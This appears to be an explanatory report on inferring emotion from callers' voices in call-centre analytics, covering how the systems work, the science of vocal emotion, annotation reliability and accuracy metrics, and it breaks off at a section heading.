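# Inferring Emotion and Intent from Callers' Voices: Scientific Validity, Bias, Regulation and Model Refusals

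## How call analytics turns a voice into a claim about feeling or intention

Call analytics software processes live or recorded telephone calls and reports on what happened in them. Companies with large call centres use it because supervisors can listen to only a sample of calls, while software can process all of them. Much of the output is routine, such as how long the call lasted, how often people interrupted each other and which products came up. Some products also report what a speaker feels or intends. They label customers as angry, stressed, ready to buy, about to leave or, occasionally, possibly fraudulent.

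Call analytics software can score either the caller or the call worker, and European law treats the two cases very differently. The caller is the customer or member of the public, even when the company placed the call. The call worker is the person whose job is to handle the call.

Engineers use the term speech emotion recognition for software that assigns an emotion label or score to speech, based on how it sounds and sometimes also on what the speaker said. Sentiment analysis is narrower and rates words as positive or negative, usually from a transcript. Vendors use the names loosely, and Fisher (2026) warns buyers in *Could Your Contact Center's Sentiment Tool Break EU Rules?* that a tool sold as "sentiment analysis" may well use the voice.

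Attempts to recognise emotion automatically in call-centre audio go back at least twenty years. According to Behavioral Signals' *Behavioral Signal Processing for Contact Centers*, a vendor's sales page, a research group called SAIL was the first to do it, in a 2005 paper by Chul-Min Lee and Shrikanth Narayanan that drew on more than 1,000 calls. Such software produces numbers, but people dispute what they mean, whether they come out worse for some speakers than for others, and when a company may collect them. The EU's AI Act has prohibited most emotion inference about workers since February 2025. AI developers also have to decide whether a general-purpose model should answer when someone gives it a recording and asks how the speaker feels.

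### A call to the bank

Suppose a woman rings her bank about a £312 charge on her card statement from a shop she has never heard of. She talks fast and loudly, and her voice shakes. "I didn't make this payment," she tells the agent, "and I want it taken off tonight."

In this hypothetical but ordinary call to a bank, the caller might be angry, frightened, about to miss a train, or standing beside a busy road. By the time she hangs up, the bank's software may have recorded her as "angry, 0.82".

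### From the recording to the score

The software first has to separate the two speakers. This is easiest when each is recorded on a separate channel. AWS's *Analyzing call center audio with Call Analytics* explains that Amazon's service accepts only two-channel audio, with the call worker on one channel and the customer on the other. If a company has a single mixed track, a program must work out who spoke when, which engineers call diarization. In *Speech Emotion Recognition for Call Centers using Self-supervised Models*, Martín-Doñas, López and colleagues did this with about 60 hours of audio from each of two Spanish call centres, one offering customer support and the other collecting debts. They discarded stretches where both people talked at once. They also discarded clips under 2.5 seconds, which often hold too little to judge emotion from, and cut long turns into pieces of less than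 20 seconds. The resulting clips averaged 7.3 seconds in the support calls and 9.1 in the debt calls. So a label usually applies to a few seconds of talk, and any score for the whole call combines those labels.

Next, a speech recogniser turns each clip into text. The Spanish team used the speech-to-text model Whisper, further trained on 500 hours of Spanish telephone speech. The bank caller's demand is now a time-stamped line of text that no longer includes the shake in her voice.

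Systems that use sound measure prosody (the pitch, loudness, timing and rhythm of speech) and voice quality (such as hoarseness, breathiness and harshness) directly from the audio. *Good vibrations* (Kamiloğlu, Fischer and Sauter, 2020), a review of research on emotion in the voice, gives the standard definitions. Air from the lungs makes the vocal folds vibrate. The number of vibrations per second is the fundamental frequency, measured in hertz, which listeners hear as pitch. They hear the energy in the sound wave as loudness. Speech rate is the number of syllables or words per second or minute.

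Jitter is how much successive vibrations vary in length. If four vibrations in a row last 5.0, 5.1, 4.9 and 5.0 milliseconds, neighbours differ by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1 milliseconds. The average difference is 0.13 milliseconds, or about 2.7% of the average length, and that percentage is the jitter. Every healthy voice has some, because muscle and tissue are never perfectly steady. A voice that audibly shakes also wobbles in pitch on a much slower cycle, a few times a second, which shows up mainly as a wider spread of pitch values.

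Research teams long measured the voice in different ways, which made their results hard to compare. Eyben, Scherer and colleagues (2016) proposed a common list of measurements in *The Geneva Minimalistic Acoustic Parameter Set (GeMAPS) for Voice Research*. It starts from 18 basic measurements, including pitch, loudness, jitter and the balance between low and high frequencies. The software summarises each one over the clip by its average and its variation around that average. Extra statistics for pitch and loudness, and a few for timing, bring the total to 62 numbers per clip, or 88 in the extended version. The software estimates speech rate without recognising words, by counting loudness peaks and separate stretches of voicing per second. The theory behind the list is that emotion alters bodily arousal and muscle tension, and that both alter the voice enough to measure. Eyben and colleagues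 present this as the field's underlying assumption.

Newer systems often replace the hand-picked list of features with the output of a large neural network that has already learned general patterns from unlabelled speech. The network turns the clip into a long row of numbers, few of which correspond to a named property such as pitch.

The classifier then maps whichever numbers it gets to a label. It learns this mapping from examples to which people have already assigned labels, called reference labels. In the Spanish project, two trained annotators heard each clip and chose from calm, nervous, angry, annoyed, surprised and satisfied. They also rated valence (how unpleasant or pleasant the speaker sounded) and arousal (how calm or activated). These labels and ratings may not describe what the speaker felt. The team later merged annoyed into angry because the two overlapped heavily, and dropped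 surprised because fewer than 30 clips in either centre had that label. A system trained on the remaining labels therefore cannot classify a caller as surprised.

The final number comes from simple arithmetic. In a typical neural classifier each label *k* gets a raw score *z*ₖ, and a formula called softmax turns the raw scores into shares that add up to one:

*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

Suppose the bank caller's clip scores 3.7 for angry, 1.7 for nervous, 0.9 for calm and 0 for satisfied. The shares are 0.82, 0.11, 0.05 and 0.02, and the software reports the largest as "angry, 0.82".

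This number reflects the model's confidence that she is angry, not how angry she is, so even mild irritation can get a high score. AWS describes the similar 0-to-1 score in its Amazon Comprehend service as the model's confidence about the caller's sentiment. The number also depends on which emotions are on the list. If "frightened" were added with a raw score of 3.5, the share for angry would fall to 0.49 for the same call.

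Products score calls on different scales. Google Cloud scores only the customer's turns, each from -1 to 1. Amazon's Contact Lens scores both people from -5 to 5. A sample file in AWS's German documentation, *Beispiel für Ausgabedateien für Contact Lens Konversationsanalysen für einen Anruf*, covers a 32-second call in which a customer cancels a subscription, is offered 20% off and stays. The customer scores -2.5 in the first quarter of the call and 5 in each of the others, for an overall 3.1. The call worker answers the cancellation with "That sounds very bad", then makes the offer, and scores -5 for that quarter.

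A manager looking at a dashboard sees little of this process. AWS's *Real-time Call Analytics* describes sentiment analysis to buyers as a way to estimate how the customer and the call worker are feeling, which turns the score for a clip into a statement about a person.

### Three designs

The processing steps above don't all appear in every product. What matters most is which of them feed the model that makes the judgement.

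In a transcript-only system, only text reaches that model. According to Genesys' *How does the EU emotion AI ban affect customer sentiment analysis*, the company's sentiment analysis scores phrases in the transcript, its empathy analysis scores the language call workers use, and neither touches biometric data. This design keeps the words and their order but discards pitch, loudness, accent and the shake in the voice, so the bank caller would get the same score if she had spoken the same sentence in a bored monotone. Buyers can't always tell from the output whether a system works this way. AWS's sample file, for example, lists a loudness figure next to the sentiment label for every turn, but the loudness may not have influenced the label.

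A classifier that uses sound adds acoustic measurements and usually keeps the words as well. Li, Dimitriadis and Stolcke, in *Acoustic and Lexical Sentiment Analysis for Customer Service Calls*, built an early version at Microsoft. They trained some models on the sound and others on the words, then combined their outputs. The two kinds of model had different strengths on positive and negative sentiment. Commercial products work similarly. Medallia's *Emotion, sentiment, and gender* describes a feature that combines acoustic measurements with word scores to label each utterance Positive, Improving, Neutral, Worsening or Negative. Such a classifier loses anything its designers didn't choose to measure. With a GeMAPS-style list, it also loses most of the sequence, because the averages for a clip look much the same whether the caller started quietly and ended up shouting or did the reverse.

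The end-to-end audio model, the newest of the three, is a language model that processes sound directly, without a transcript. *The Deployment of End-to-End Audio Language Models* (He, Qi et al., 2025) contrasts it with Alexa, Siri and ChatGPT's first voice mode, which transcribed speech first. The newer models receive intonation, emphasis, pauses, laughter, background noise and the presence of other speakers. They also receive cues to age, gender, race and identity, even if the company only wants to detect anger. He, Qi and colleagues therefore argue that a company should first ask whether the task needs audio at all.

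In *Real-Time Mitigation of Negative Emotion in Customer Care Calls*, Gangopadhyay and Mehrabani (2026), who work at the voice software company SoundHound AI, describe a system meant for live use that flags negative emotion at each turn the caller takes. To get training data, they had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash label about 32,000 utterances from real calls as negative or non-negative, with the preceding exchanges supplied as text. The verbal cues in their instructions to Gemini include swearing, complaints about the system and repeated requests. The vocal cues are higher pitch, more volume, a tight or harsh strain, and sudden changes in loudness or speed. The bank caller's voice has the volume and arguably the strain, but she hasn't sworn.

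Gemini would be too slow and expensive to run on every turn, so Gangopadhyay and Mehrabani used its labels to train a smaller audio model with 7 billion parameters. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to imitate the 7-billion-parameter one, intended to run on ordinary processors during a call. The live model receives only the audio of the current utterance, while Gemini also has access to what came before.

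A company that uses a large general-purpose audio model may not need to train anything. It can send the model the clip with a written question, which doesn't have to fit a fixed list of labels. It could ask whether the caller is angry, about to close her account, or lying about the payment.

### What companies do with the output

Some of the output goes straight back to the call worker. Cogito, a company that specialised in live coaching, said in its AWS listing that it analyses more than 200 acoustic and lexical signals in milliseconds and gives call workers cues on how to adjust their behaviour. Verint, a larger vendor, bought Cogito in 2024. Mitchell (2024) reported in *Verint Acquires Cogito, Develops a Bot That Scores Live Customer Conversations* that Verint then released a bot that scores every call as it happens and alerts supervisors when they should step in or offer praise. Verint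 claims in its advertising that one telecoms company cut 30 seconds from its calls and sold more with the coaching bot.

Scores also determine where a call goes. Gangopadhyay and Mehrabani want to use their scores to transfer upset callers from an automated system to a person, or to make the automated replies more empathetic. Fisher imagines a bank call much like the one above, in which the platform tags the caller as "frustrated" and sends her to a retention queue, where the call worker sees a prompt to calm things down. Retention queues are meant to stop customers from leaving, often by offering them something, so a woman who only wants a charge removed could end up discussing a better account.

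The main use of call analytics on call workers is quality scoring, which can affect their pay. Pannini and Benassi (2026), in *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*, surveyed more than 700 workers in UK call centres in November 2025. In telecoms and finance, 81.3% were under constant voice recording, which typically includes sentiment analysis. Union representatives told Pannini and Benassi that sentiment-related measures can move the variable part of a worker's pay by up to 40%. AWS's *Amazon Connect Contact Lens now lets you enable or disable sentiment analysis* (2025) announced a setting, aimed at companies with compliance obligations, that turns off sentiment analysis but keeps transcripts and summaries. AWS gives an internal company complaints line as an example of where to use it.

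The boldest claims are about what callers will do next. Behavioral Signals tells prospective clients that its analysis of how people sound can predict whether a customer will leave, buy, pay on time or default on a loan, and lists fraud detection among the uses. Martín-Doñas and colleagues also mention lie detection as a possible use of vocal cues in call centres. This is tempting for a bank because some people who dispute a card charge are victims of fraud and others are attempting it. The bank could apply two rules to the woman's shaking voice at once, one sending her to a sympathetic specialist and the other holding up her refund.

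## What an emotion label describes

When a bank's software records a caller as "angry, 0.82", the word "angry" could refer to what she feels, what she lets show, or what a listener would hear. Confusing these usually does little harm in ordinary conversation, but a company that reroutes calls or delays refunds because of the label needs to know which meaning applies, because the evidence is much better for some than for others.

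### Felt, displayed and heard

Suppose the £312 was most of the caller's rent money, and she thinks a thief has her card details. She is frightened, so she talks quickly and loudly, and the call worker, who deals with complaints all day, thinks she is angry.

Or suppose she is furious because this is the third such charge this year, but she learned from a decade of hotel work that polite customers get more done. She slows down, lowers her voice and says she'd be grateful for any help. She feels angry but sounds courteous, so the software marks her as calm. Some callers feel little but feign outrage because they believe banks move faster for a customer who sounds outraged.

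Juslin and Laukka's *Communication of Emotions in Vocal Expression and Music Performance* (2003), a review still central to this field, distinguishes two kinds of influence on an emotional voice. "Push" effects come from the body, as when tense muscles and quick breathing alter the sound, while "pull" effects come from external influences such as social norms or something the speaker hopes to gain. Most emotional speech mixes the two, so a recording of a frightened hotel employee captures the effects of both fear and job training.

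Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn't Making It*, argue that research on faces has also conflated how people produce expressions, how accurately others read the feeling behind them, and how others respond to an expression's appearance whatever the person feels. The distinction matters just as much for voices. A listening test that uses actors' voices shows how people respond to a sound, but it can't show how well they read feelings, because the actors may not feel the emotions they portray.

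Listeners distinguish between the emotion a speaker expresses and what the speaker feels. Zhang and Pell (2022), in *Cultural differences in vocal expression analysis*, played emotional speech in English, Mandarin and Hindi to Canadian and Chinese participants, who separately rated how intense the expression was and how intense the speaker's feelings were. Both groups judged the feelings to be at least as strong as the expression, and the gap was largest for agitated, negative emotions. A call worker who makes the same adjustment will think the bank caller is even angrier than she sounds.

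### What the theories predict about the voice

There is no agreed definition of emotion, so it is unsettled what an emotion label should describe. In NYU Steinhardt's *Alexa, Am I Happy?*, Edward Kang, who studies speech emotion recognition, lists some possible definitions: a private feeling or experience, a reaction in the body, a pattern in the brain, or some mixture of these. The main theories of emotion predict different things about what a voice could reveal.

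Basic emotion theory, which the psychologist Paul Ekman made famous, holds that humans have a small set of innate emotions, each of which evolved to deal with a recurring problem. Anger, for example, deals with a frustrated plan, and fear with a threat to oneself. Juslin and Laukka, who work within this tradition, predict that each basic emotion has its own pattern of sound, which people recognise across cultures and children learn to recognise early. If they are right, the emotion labels a classifier uses can refer to real categories.

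Dimensional theories instead describe emotion by valence and arousal. Anger and fear are both unpleasant and highly activated, so they score similarly on these scales. On this view, software could be good at telling an agitated caller from a calm one and still have difficulty distinguishing anger from fear.

Appraisal theories explain emotions by how a person evaluates events. In the psychologist Klaus Scherer's version, a person checks in turn whether an event is new, is pleasant, helps or hinders their goals, is something they can cope with, and fits their standards. Each answer affects the muscles and the autonomic nervous system, and even the amount of saliva in the mouth, which changes the voice. The bank caller's answers might be the same for anger and fear until she considers whether she can cope. She gets angry if she is confident that the bank must refund her, and scared if she thinks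 the money has gone. The theory predicts that her voice changes from moment to moment as her evaluation changes, which fits badly with one label per clip.

Constructionist theories, which Lisa Feldman Barrett has done the most to develop, treat "anger" as a category whose members vary a great deal. People express anger differently at work, at home, and with a stranger who can decide whether they get a refund. These theories therefore predict no stable vocal signature for anger, and hold that listeners infer much of a speaker's emotion from what they know about the situation. In *Context Reconsidered*, Barrett uses a photograph of Serena Williams taken just after she beat her sister at the 2008 US Open. The emotion her face appears to show changes completely once the viewer learns who she is and what has just happened.

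The gap between the camps is smaller than it looks, at least for someone buying software, because both expect that many angry callers won't match the vocal pattern the software uses to detect anger. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) quotes Dacher Keltner and Daniel Cordaro, who write in the basic emotion tradition, as accepting that no set of facial movements "or vocal cues" corresponds one-to-one with every experience of an emotion. Basic emotion theorists say that a typical pattern exists but is distorted by manners, culture and self-control, while constructionists say there was never a typical pattern.

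### What listeners can hear

In the usual experiment, a researcher asks an actor to say a neutral sentence several times, once angrily, once fearfully, and so on. Because the words stay the same, any difference comes from the delivery. Listeners then pick an emotion from a list for each recording.

Juslin and Laukka found 104 studies of the voice, 39 of which reported enough data to combine. Tests with more options are harder, so they converted every result to a score called pi, which puts it on the scale of a two-way choice. On that scale, guessing scores 0.50 and the maximum is 1. The average was 0.90 when speakers and listeners shared a culture. Juslin and Laukka equate 0.89, the average for speech and music together, with about 70% correct on a five-option test, where guessing would get 20%. Listeners recognized anger and sadness best, at 0.93 each, followed by fear at 0.88, happiness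 at 0.87 and tenderness at 0.82.

These are good results, and they mean that the voice carries information about emotion and that untrained people can use it. But an answer counted as correct when it matched the emotion the speaker was trying to express, so a cheerful actor performing rage was still labelled angry. The forced choice probably raised accuracy too, since listeners couldn't answer "tired" or "in a hurry" if those weren't on the list. Very few studies reported which emotions listeners mixed up, so Juslin and Laukka couldn't correct for listeners who got the angry clips right by calling every loud clip angry.

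They also reviewed 77 studies that reported how each emotion sounds. The table below is a count of the results they list, and a few studies contribute more than one.

| Emotion | Fast speech | Loud voice | High pitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 28 of 35 results | 30 of 32 | 33 of 43 |
| Fear | 24 of 29 | 11 of 22 | 28 of 39 |
| Happiness | 22 of 33 | 20 of 26 | 34 of 38 |
| Sadness | 1 of 36 | 1 of 32 | 4 of 45 |

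If a caller talks fast, loudly and at a high pitch, one can be fairly sure that she isn't sad, but it's much harder to tell whether she is angry, afraid or happy. These emotions look alike on all three measures, as a dimensional theorist would expect, because they all tend to involve high arousal. Loudness doesn't reliably separate anger from fear, since fear was loud in 11 results and quiet in 8. Juslin and Laukka suggest that mild fear is quiet and panic is loud. In the few studies that measured regularity, irregular pitch, loudness or timing went with anger, fear and sadness, while happy voices were regular. The shake in the bank caller's voice is therefore some evidence that she is upset, but it doesn't favor anger over fear.

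Still, listeners usually distinguished acted anger from acted fear. They must have used voice quality, the melody of the sentence or combinations of cues not captured by a count like this. A good classifier could in principle learn to do the same.

Listeners recognise emotion somewhat less accurately when the speaker is from another culture. In Juslin and Laukka's data, average accuracy fell from 0.90 to 0.84. Accuracy for anger stayed high, at 0.91, but for happiness it dropped to 0.74. Laukka and Elfenbein's later and larger meta-analysis, *Cross-Cultural Emotion Recognition and In-Group Advantage in Vocal Expression*, covers 37 studies, with speakers from 26 cultural groups and listeners from 44. Listeners recognised a wide range of emotions across cultures at better than chance, but did better within their own.

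That result pooled speech with sounds such as laughs and sighs, which may make emotion seem easier to recognise from speech than it is. *Superior Communication of Positive Emotions Through Nonverbal Vocalisations Compared to Speech Prosody* tested 22 positive emotions on Dutch and then Chinese listeners and found that nonverbal sounds conveyed them better than speech prosody. The difference matters for phone calls because someone disputing a card charge may sigh but will mostly talk.

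An earlier meta-analysis, Elfenbein and Ambady's *On the universality and cultural specificity of emotion recognition* (2002), found the same advantage for one's own group. It also found that members of majority groups were worse at judging minority groups than the other way round, which matters for anyone hiring annotators. The advantage was smaller when groups had more contact with each other, including by telephone.

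### Actors and everyone else

Of the 104 studies Juslin and Laukka reviewed, 87% used actors' portrayals. Only 12% used natural speech, mainly in studies of fear in aviation accidents, and 7% tried to induce a mood in speakers first. There was almost no evidence of how ordinary people sound when they are mildly annoyed with a company.

It is unclear how much this matters. In Juslin and Laukka's data, recognition scores were lower for natural recordings (a correlation of -0.24), but the effect was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for other differences between the studies, such as whether speakers and listeners shared a culture. Listeners also scored well above chance on natural speech. Researchers may have inflated the scores for acted speech by discarding unconvincing recordings before the test, although Juslin and Laukka point to similar scores in studies that kept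 them all.

Later work does find that spontaneous expressions differ from acted ones. *Unrequited Emotions* (Wong, Talat and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 88 papers on speech emotion recognition, cites a 2018 comparison by Juslin and others for this finding. *The Wisdom of the Body* (Juslin, Harmat and Laukka, 2018) reported that listeners' autonomic arousal, the body's involuntary activation, differs between spontaneous and posed vocal emotion. If so, a system trained on actors may be learning a somewhat different signal from the one on the bank's phone line.

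### Three tests from research on faces

Barrett and colleagues give the most careful account of what it would take to read an emotion from an expression, though their work is on faces. They reviewed the evidence on six emotions (anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise) and asked whether it justified how companies, courts and security services were using it. They included their own earlier experiments among those that relied on posed faces without context.

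They call the step from an expression to a feeling a reverse inference. Written as a probability, the bank wants

*P*(angry | sounds like this)

whereas many experiments measure something closer to the opposite, *P*(sounds like this | angry). The two can be far apart. Imagine 100 callers who dispute a charge, of whom 30 are angry, 30 are frightened and 40 are calm. Say that 24 of the angry callers speak fast and loudly, along with 15 of the frightened ones and 4 of the calm ones. Then 80% of angry callers sound this way, but only 24 of the 43 people who sound this way are angry, or 56%. The voice has told the bank something, since it started at 30%. It would still be wrong about 19 callers out of 43.

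Barrett and colleagues' first test is reliability, which is whether people who feel the emotion regularly produce the expression. The 80% in the example measures this. Specificity is whether the expression occurs with that emotion and not with others, and the 15 frightened callers count against it. Generalisability is whether the result holds in other settings or populations, for instance in daily life as well as in a laboratory, or among people in small, remote societies as well as Western students. In the AI Act's preamble, EU legislators later cited weaknesses on the same three points as reasons for restricting emotion recognition.

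Facial expressions are unreliable signs of emotion. People scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but they also do other things when angry, and they scowl when they are confused or concentrating. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* gives results from a meta-analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants. The correlation between the predicted expression and a measure of the emotion was 0.31. People made the predicted expression in about 22% of the episodes in which they had the emotion.

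The same tests apply to the voice, as they do to any outward sign of an inner state. Scores for the face don't carry over, because the voice works differently and conveys some emotions better than others. Juslin and Laukka note that happiness is usually the easiest emotion to recognise in a face, while anger and sadness are the easiest in the voice. The 22% figure is for faces, so it doesn't measure how well voice software works.

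Voice research needs its own version of the studies behind that figure, in which researchers measure what people do while they are having an emotion. On reliability, the acoustic results for anger are fairly consistent, but mostly for people who were told to sound angry. Specificity looks poor for pitch, loudness or speed alone, and better for whatever cues human listeners use. There is decent evidence that the results generalise across cultures, although listeners are less accurate with speakers from outside their own. There is very little evidence that they generalise from the recording studio to the customer helpline.

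Barrett and colleagues add a fourth requirement, validity, which researchers almost never test. A sign that met the other three might still not justify a conclusion about what someone feels, because the researcher needs an independent way of knowing the feeling. For voice software, this problem arises as soon as someone has to write the reference labels.

### Who decides that a clip is angry

Developers can't train a classifier on feelings directly, so they get their reference labels in other ways. For acted speech, the label can be the emotion in the script. For real calls, developers rarely ask the callers what they felt. They usually pay people to listen and label the emotion, as Martín-Doñas and colleagues did with their Spanish recordings, or use a language model, as Gangopadhyay and Mehrabani did. If several annotators disagree, a developer may take a majority vote or average their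 ratings, which reduces their differing judgments to a single answer.

Wong and colleagues conclude that a system trained on outsiders' labels learns how third parties perceive a speaker, although researchers often present the task as finding the speaker's true emotion. If annotators consistently label frightened people as angry, the software will learn to do the same, and tests based on those labels will count its mistakes as correct.

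Researchers check labels by measuring how far annotators agree. Raw agreement is misleading, because two people who label at random will agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure for two annotators, corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of clips on which they agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two annotators mark clips as "angry" or "not angry", and each calls half of them angry. By chance they would both say "angry" on a quarter of the clips and both say "not angry" on another quarter, so *p*ₑ is 0.5. If they agree on 70% of the clips, kappa is (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4, which means their agreement is 40% of the way from chance to perfect.

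The correction for chance lowers the score more when an emotion is rare, as anger is on most helplines. If each annotator calls only 10% of clips angry, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. Two annotators who agree on 90% of clips then get a kappa of 0.44, barely higher than the kappa of the pair who agreed on 70%.

Kappa measures agreement between listeners, so it can be high even when their labels are wrong. For example, two annotators who both mistake the bank caller's fear for anger agree perfectly.

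### Customers who labelled their own messages

Checking whether outsiders judge customers' emotions correctly requires asking the customers. Labat, Demeester and Hoste (2025) did this for customer service in *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz*. Their results are the closest available to the bank's situation, but the match is weaker than it first appears because the customers typed rather than spoke.

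Labat and colleagues used a Wizard of Oz design, in which participants believe they are dealing with a machine while a person secretly operates it. They had 179 Dutch speakers play customers of airlines, online shops, travel sites and telecoms companies, in 12 chats each. Eight student workers posed as the chatbot, with instructions to steer each conversation towards a good, neutral or bad ending. Some of the workers were deliberately unhelpful. Afterwards, each participant labelled their own messages from their first chat, choosing from eleven emotions plus "neutral". Three outside annotators labelled the same 838 messages.

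Labat and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is interpreted much like kappa: 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The outsiders' agreement with one another was 0.61, while their agreement with the people who wrote the messages averaged 0.21.

The outsiders agreed closely with each other when the words made the emotion obvious. Kappa was 0.96 for gratitude, because people express it by typing "thank you", but 0.55 for anger, 0.32 for annoyance and 0.27 for fear. The outsiders' labels matched the participants' own especially poorly for fear. On average, in more than 70% of the cases where anyone labelled a message as fearful, only the participant did. The match was better for anger than for most emotions, but the outsiders and the participants both labelled a message as angry in only 23% of the cases where either did. Some participants who said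 they were annoyed seemed neutral to the outsiders.

Labat and colleagues cite earlier work that found the same pattern. People wrote about events from their lives, and readers agreed more with each other than with the writers about how the writers had evaluated those events.

The 0.21 figure doesn't isolate the accuracy of outside judgement, because the annotators had training and the participants had none, so some of the gap may come from people using the labels differently. For example, a participant who writes "I want a refund" might mark it neutral where the annotator marks "desire", even though the participant isn't hiding any feeling. Participants also labelled from memory, over 83% of them were between 18 and 26, and none had actually lost a suitcase. On the phone, a listener would also hear the voice, which might reduce some disagreements but create others if fear sounds like anger.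 The size of the gap for speech is unknown until somebody runs this study on calls. The chat results do show that reasonably good agreement among trained annotators doesn't guarantee that they are picking up what the customer feels.

### From a sound to a feeling

The bank's conclusion that its caller feels angry depends on a chain of claims:

1. Emotions change the voice in ways that a microphone can pick up.
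2. The changes differ enough between emotions for a listener or a program to tell them apart.
3. The labels that the software learned from match what the speakers felt.
4. What is true of the recordings in the research is true of live calls from strangers.
5. The software gives the labels that the annotators would have given.

The first claim is the safest. Anger tightens the muscles of the larynx and raises the air pressure below it, which changes the timbre of the voice. Scherer points out that many species express states linked to physiological arousal in vocalisations, often with similar acoustic patterns. The second claim holds fairly well for acted speech, and better for agitation than for any particular emotion. The third is the weakest. Hardly anyone has tested it, and when Labat and colleagues did, in text, it mostly failed. The fourth has little support, and the fifth is an engineering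 question about accuracy on real calls.

Researchers who defend vocal emotion recognition have a good answer to much of this, because they never claimed that each vocal signal matches a single emotion. Juslin and Laukka describe the signals as probabilistic, so a louder voice often signifies anger, but not always. An ambiguous signal can still be useful, which is why doctors take a patient's temperature even though many illnesses cause fever. People have relied on each other's voices for a very long time, and it would be strange if they had learned nothing from them. Defenders can also question the use of self-reports as a benchmark. Customers misremember, and some are too proud to admit that a chatbot made them angry, so a mismatch with their self-reports doesn't prove that the listener was wrong.

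This seems right, and it rules out the view that a voice reveals nothing about feeling, but it doesn't justify the bank in concluding "she is angry". A doctor knows roughly how often each illness causes a fever and orders another test before operating. The bank has no comparable figures for its callers, and its software may never ask a follow-up question. And if self-reports are too unreliable to show that listeners are wrong, they can't show that listeners are right either, so a vendor has no way to back up a claim that its software identifies feelings accurately.

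The label is better supported as a prediction that most people who heard this clip would say the caller sounds angry. That's enough for a supervisor who wants to find heated-sounding calls for someone to listen to. But writing "angry about disputed charge" in the customer's file makes a claim about what she felt. If she was frightened about her rent, the note is false, even if most listeners would have heard anger.

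## How accurate emotion recognition is on real calls

In tests of emotion recognition, "accurate" nearly always means that the software's labels match those of human listeners. Its apparent accuracy depends on which recordings the researchers chose and, more than one might expect, on how they calculated the score.

### Keeping score

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of clips that get the right label. It is misleading for phone calls because most of the speech is neutral. Suppose 10 clips out of 100 are angry and 90 are calm. A program that labels every clip calm is 90% accurate but never finds an angry caller. A second program that finds 8 of the 10 angry clips and wrongly flags 9 of the calm ones is far more useful, but its accuracy is only 89%.

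Researchers therefore prefer scores that count rare emotions as heavily as common ones. Recall is the share of the clips with a given label that the software finds. The useless program has a recall of 100% for calm and 0% for anger, an average of 50%, while the second program averages 85%. Precision is the share of the software's flags that are right, which for the second program is 8 out of 17, or 47%. The F1 score combines the two for each label:

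F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores across all the labels. The useless program scores 0.47 and the second one 0.76, so macro-F1 is a much better guide to which one a company should buy.

Ratings of valence and arousal need a different measure, because they are points on a scale. The usual one is the concordance correlation coefficient, or CCC:

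CCC = 2*s*ₓᵧ / (*s*ₓ² + *s*ᵧ² + (*x̄* − *ȳ*)²)

Here *x* stands for the software's ratings and *y* for the listeners' ratings. The top of the fraction uses their covariance (how far they rise and fall together), and the bottom uses their variances and the gap between their averages. Perfect agreement gives 1. Suppose both sets of ratings have a variance of 1, and the software rates every clip one point higher than the listeners do. An ordinary correlation would be 1, but the CCC is 0.67.

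A system's accuracy can be much higher than its average recall, as a small hospital test shows. *Benchmarking Open-Source Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Mandarin Spine Clinic Consultations* (Yeung, He and colleagues, 2026) tested three free systems on 65 utterances, each from a different patient or relative. Up to six trained annotators labelled each utterance, and 38 were labelled neutral, so answering "neutral" every time would have been right 58.5% of the time. Two of the systems gave identical answers and got 40 right (61.5%). The third got 36 right, fewer than answering "neutral" every time would have. The two better systems identified half of the six happy utterances and none of the sad, fearful, angry or surprised ones. Their recall averaged 24.6% across the six categories, compared with about 16.7% for random guessing.

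Yeung and colleagues also calculated a score of 87.2% from the same 40 correct answers. For each emotion, they counted how often the system was right about whether an utterance had that emotion, then averaged the results. Only three utterances were angry, so a system that never answers "angry" is right about anger for the other 62. A program that always answered "neutral" would score 86.2% on this measure. Giving rare emotions more weight raises the two systems' scores to 92.5%, a figure a vendor could advertise without stating anything false.

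The test included only three angry utterances, too few to show much about anger. The annotators agreed poorly, with a median kappa of 0.23. Mandarin also uses pitch to tell words apart, which may cause errors in software trained mostly on other languages.

### What researchers test on

Most published scores don't come from phone calls. Of the 88 papers that Wong and colleagues surveyed, 64% used at least one of six popular datasets and 35% used nothing else. Four of the six contain acted speech. The most popular, IEMOCAP, has about 12 hours of actors performing scripted and improvised scenes in pairs. It appears in 41% of the papers and in close to 60% of those published since 2016.

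Researchers in speech emotion recognition say they want to improve voice assistants, mental health care, or the handling of emergency and customer service calls. Wong and colleagues found that IEMOCAP, a dataset of performed scenes, was used for every purpose on their list. Sixteen papers relied on IEMOCAP alone, and only two of those mentioned entertainment, the purpose that performed scenes suit best. Another 16 papers gave health care as a motive, and 11 of them tested on speech that was almost entirely acted.

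The emotions studied are also a poor match for call centres. Helpline callers are probably frustrated much more often than they are angry, but 76% of the papers include anger and 3% include frustration, even though the IEMOCAP dataset has a label for frustration.

Using the same few datasets lets researchers compare their methods, but the resulting scores do not reliably predict performance in other settings. Wong and colleagues cite evidence that systems transfer badly even between laboratory datasets collected in similar ways. Khalifa University's *Mapping the Emotional Landscape of Speech with Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which summarises a review of 51 studies of emotion in conversations, also warns that acted data can inflate results.

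Martín-Doñas and colleagues used the same methods on IEMOCAP and on their Spanish customer support calls, which gives some idea of the size of the drop. Their best macro-F1 was 0.74 on IEMOCAP and 0.57 on the calls, with four emotions in each. Part of the gap may come from the labels, which differ between the two datasets.

### Spontaneous speech from podcasts

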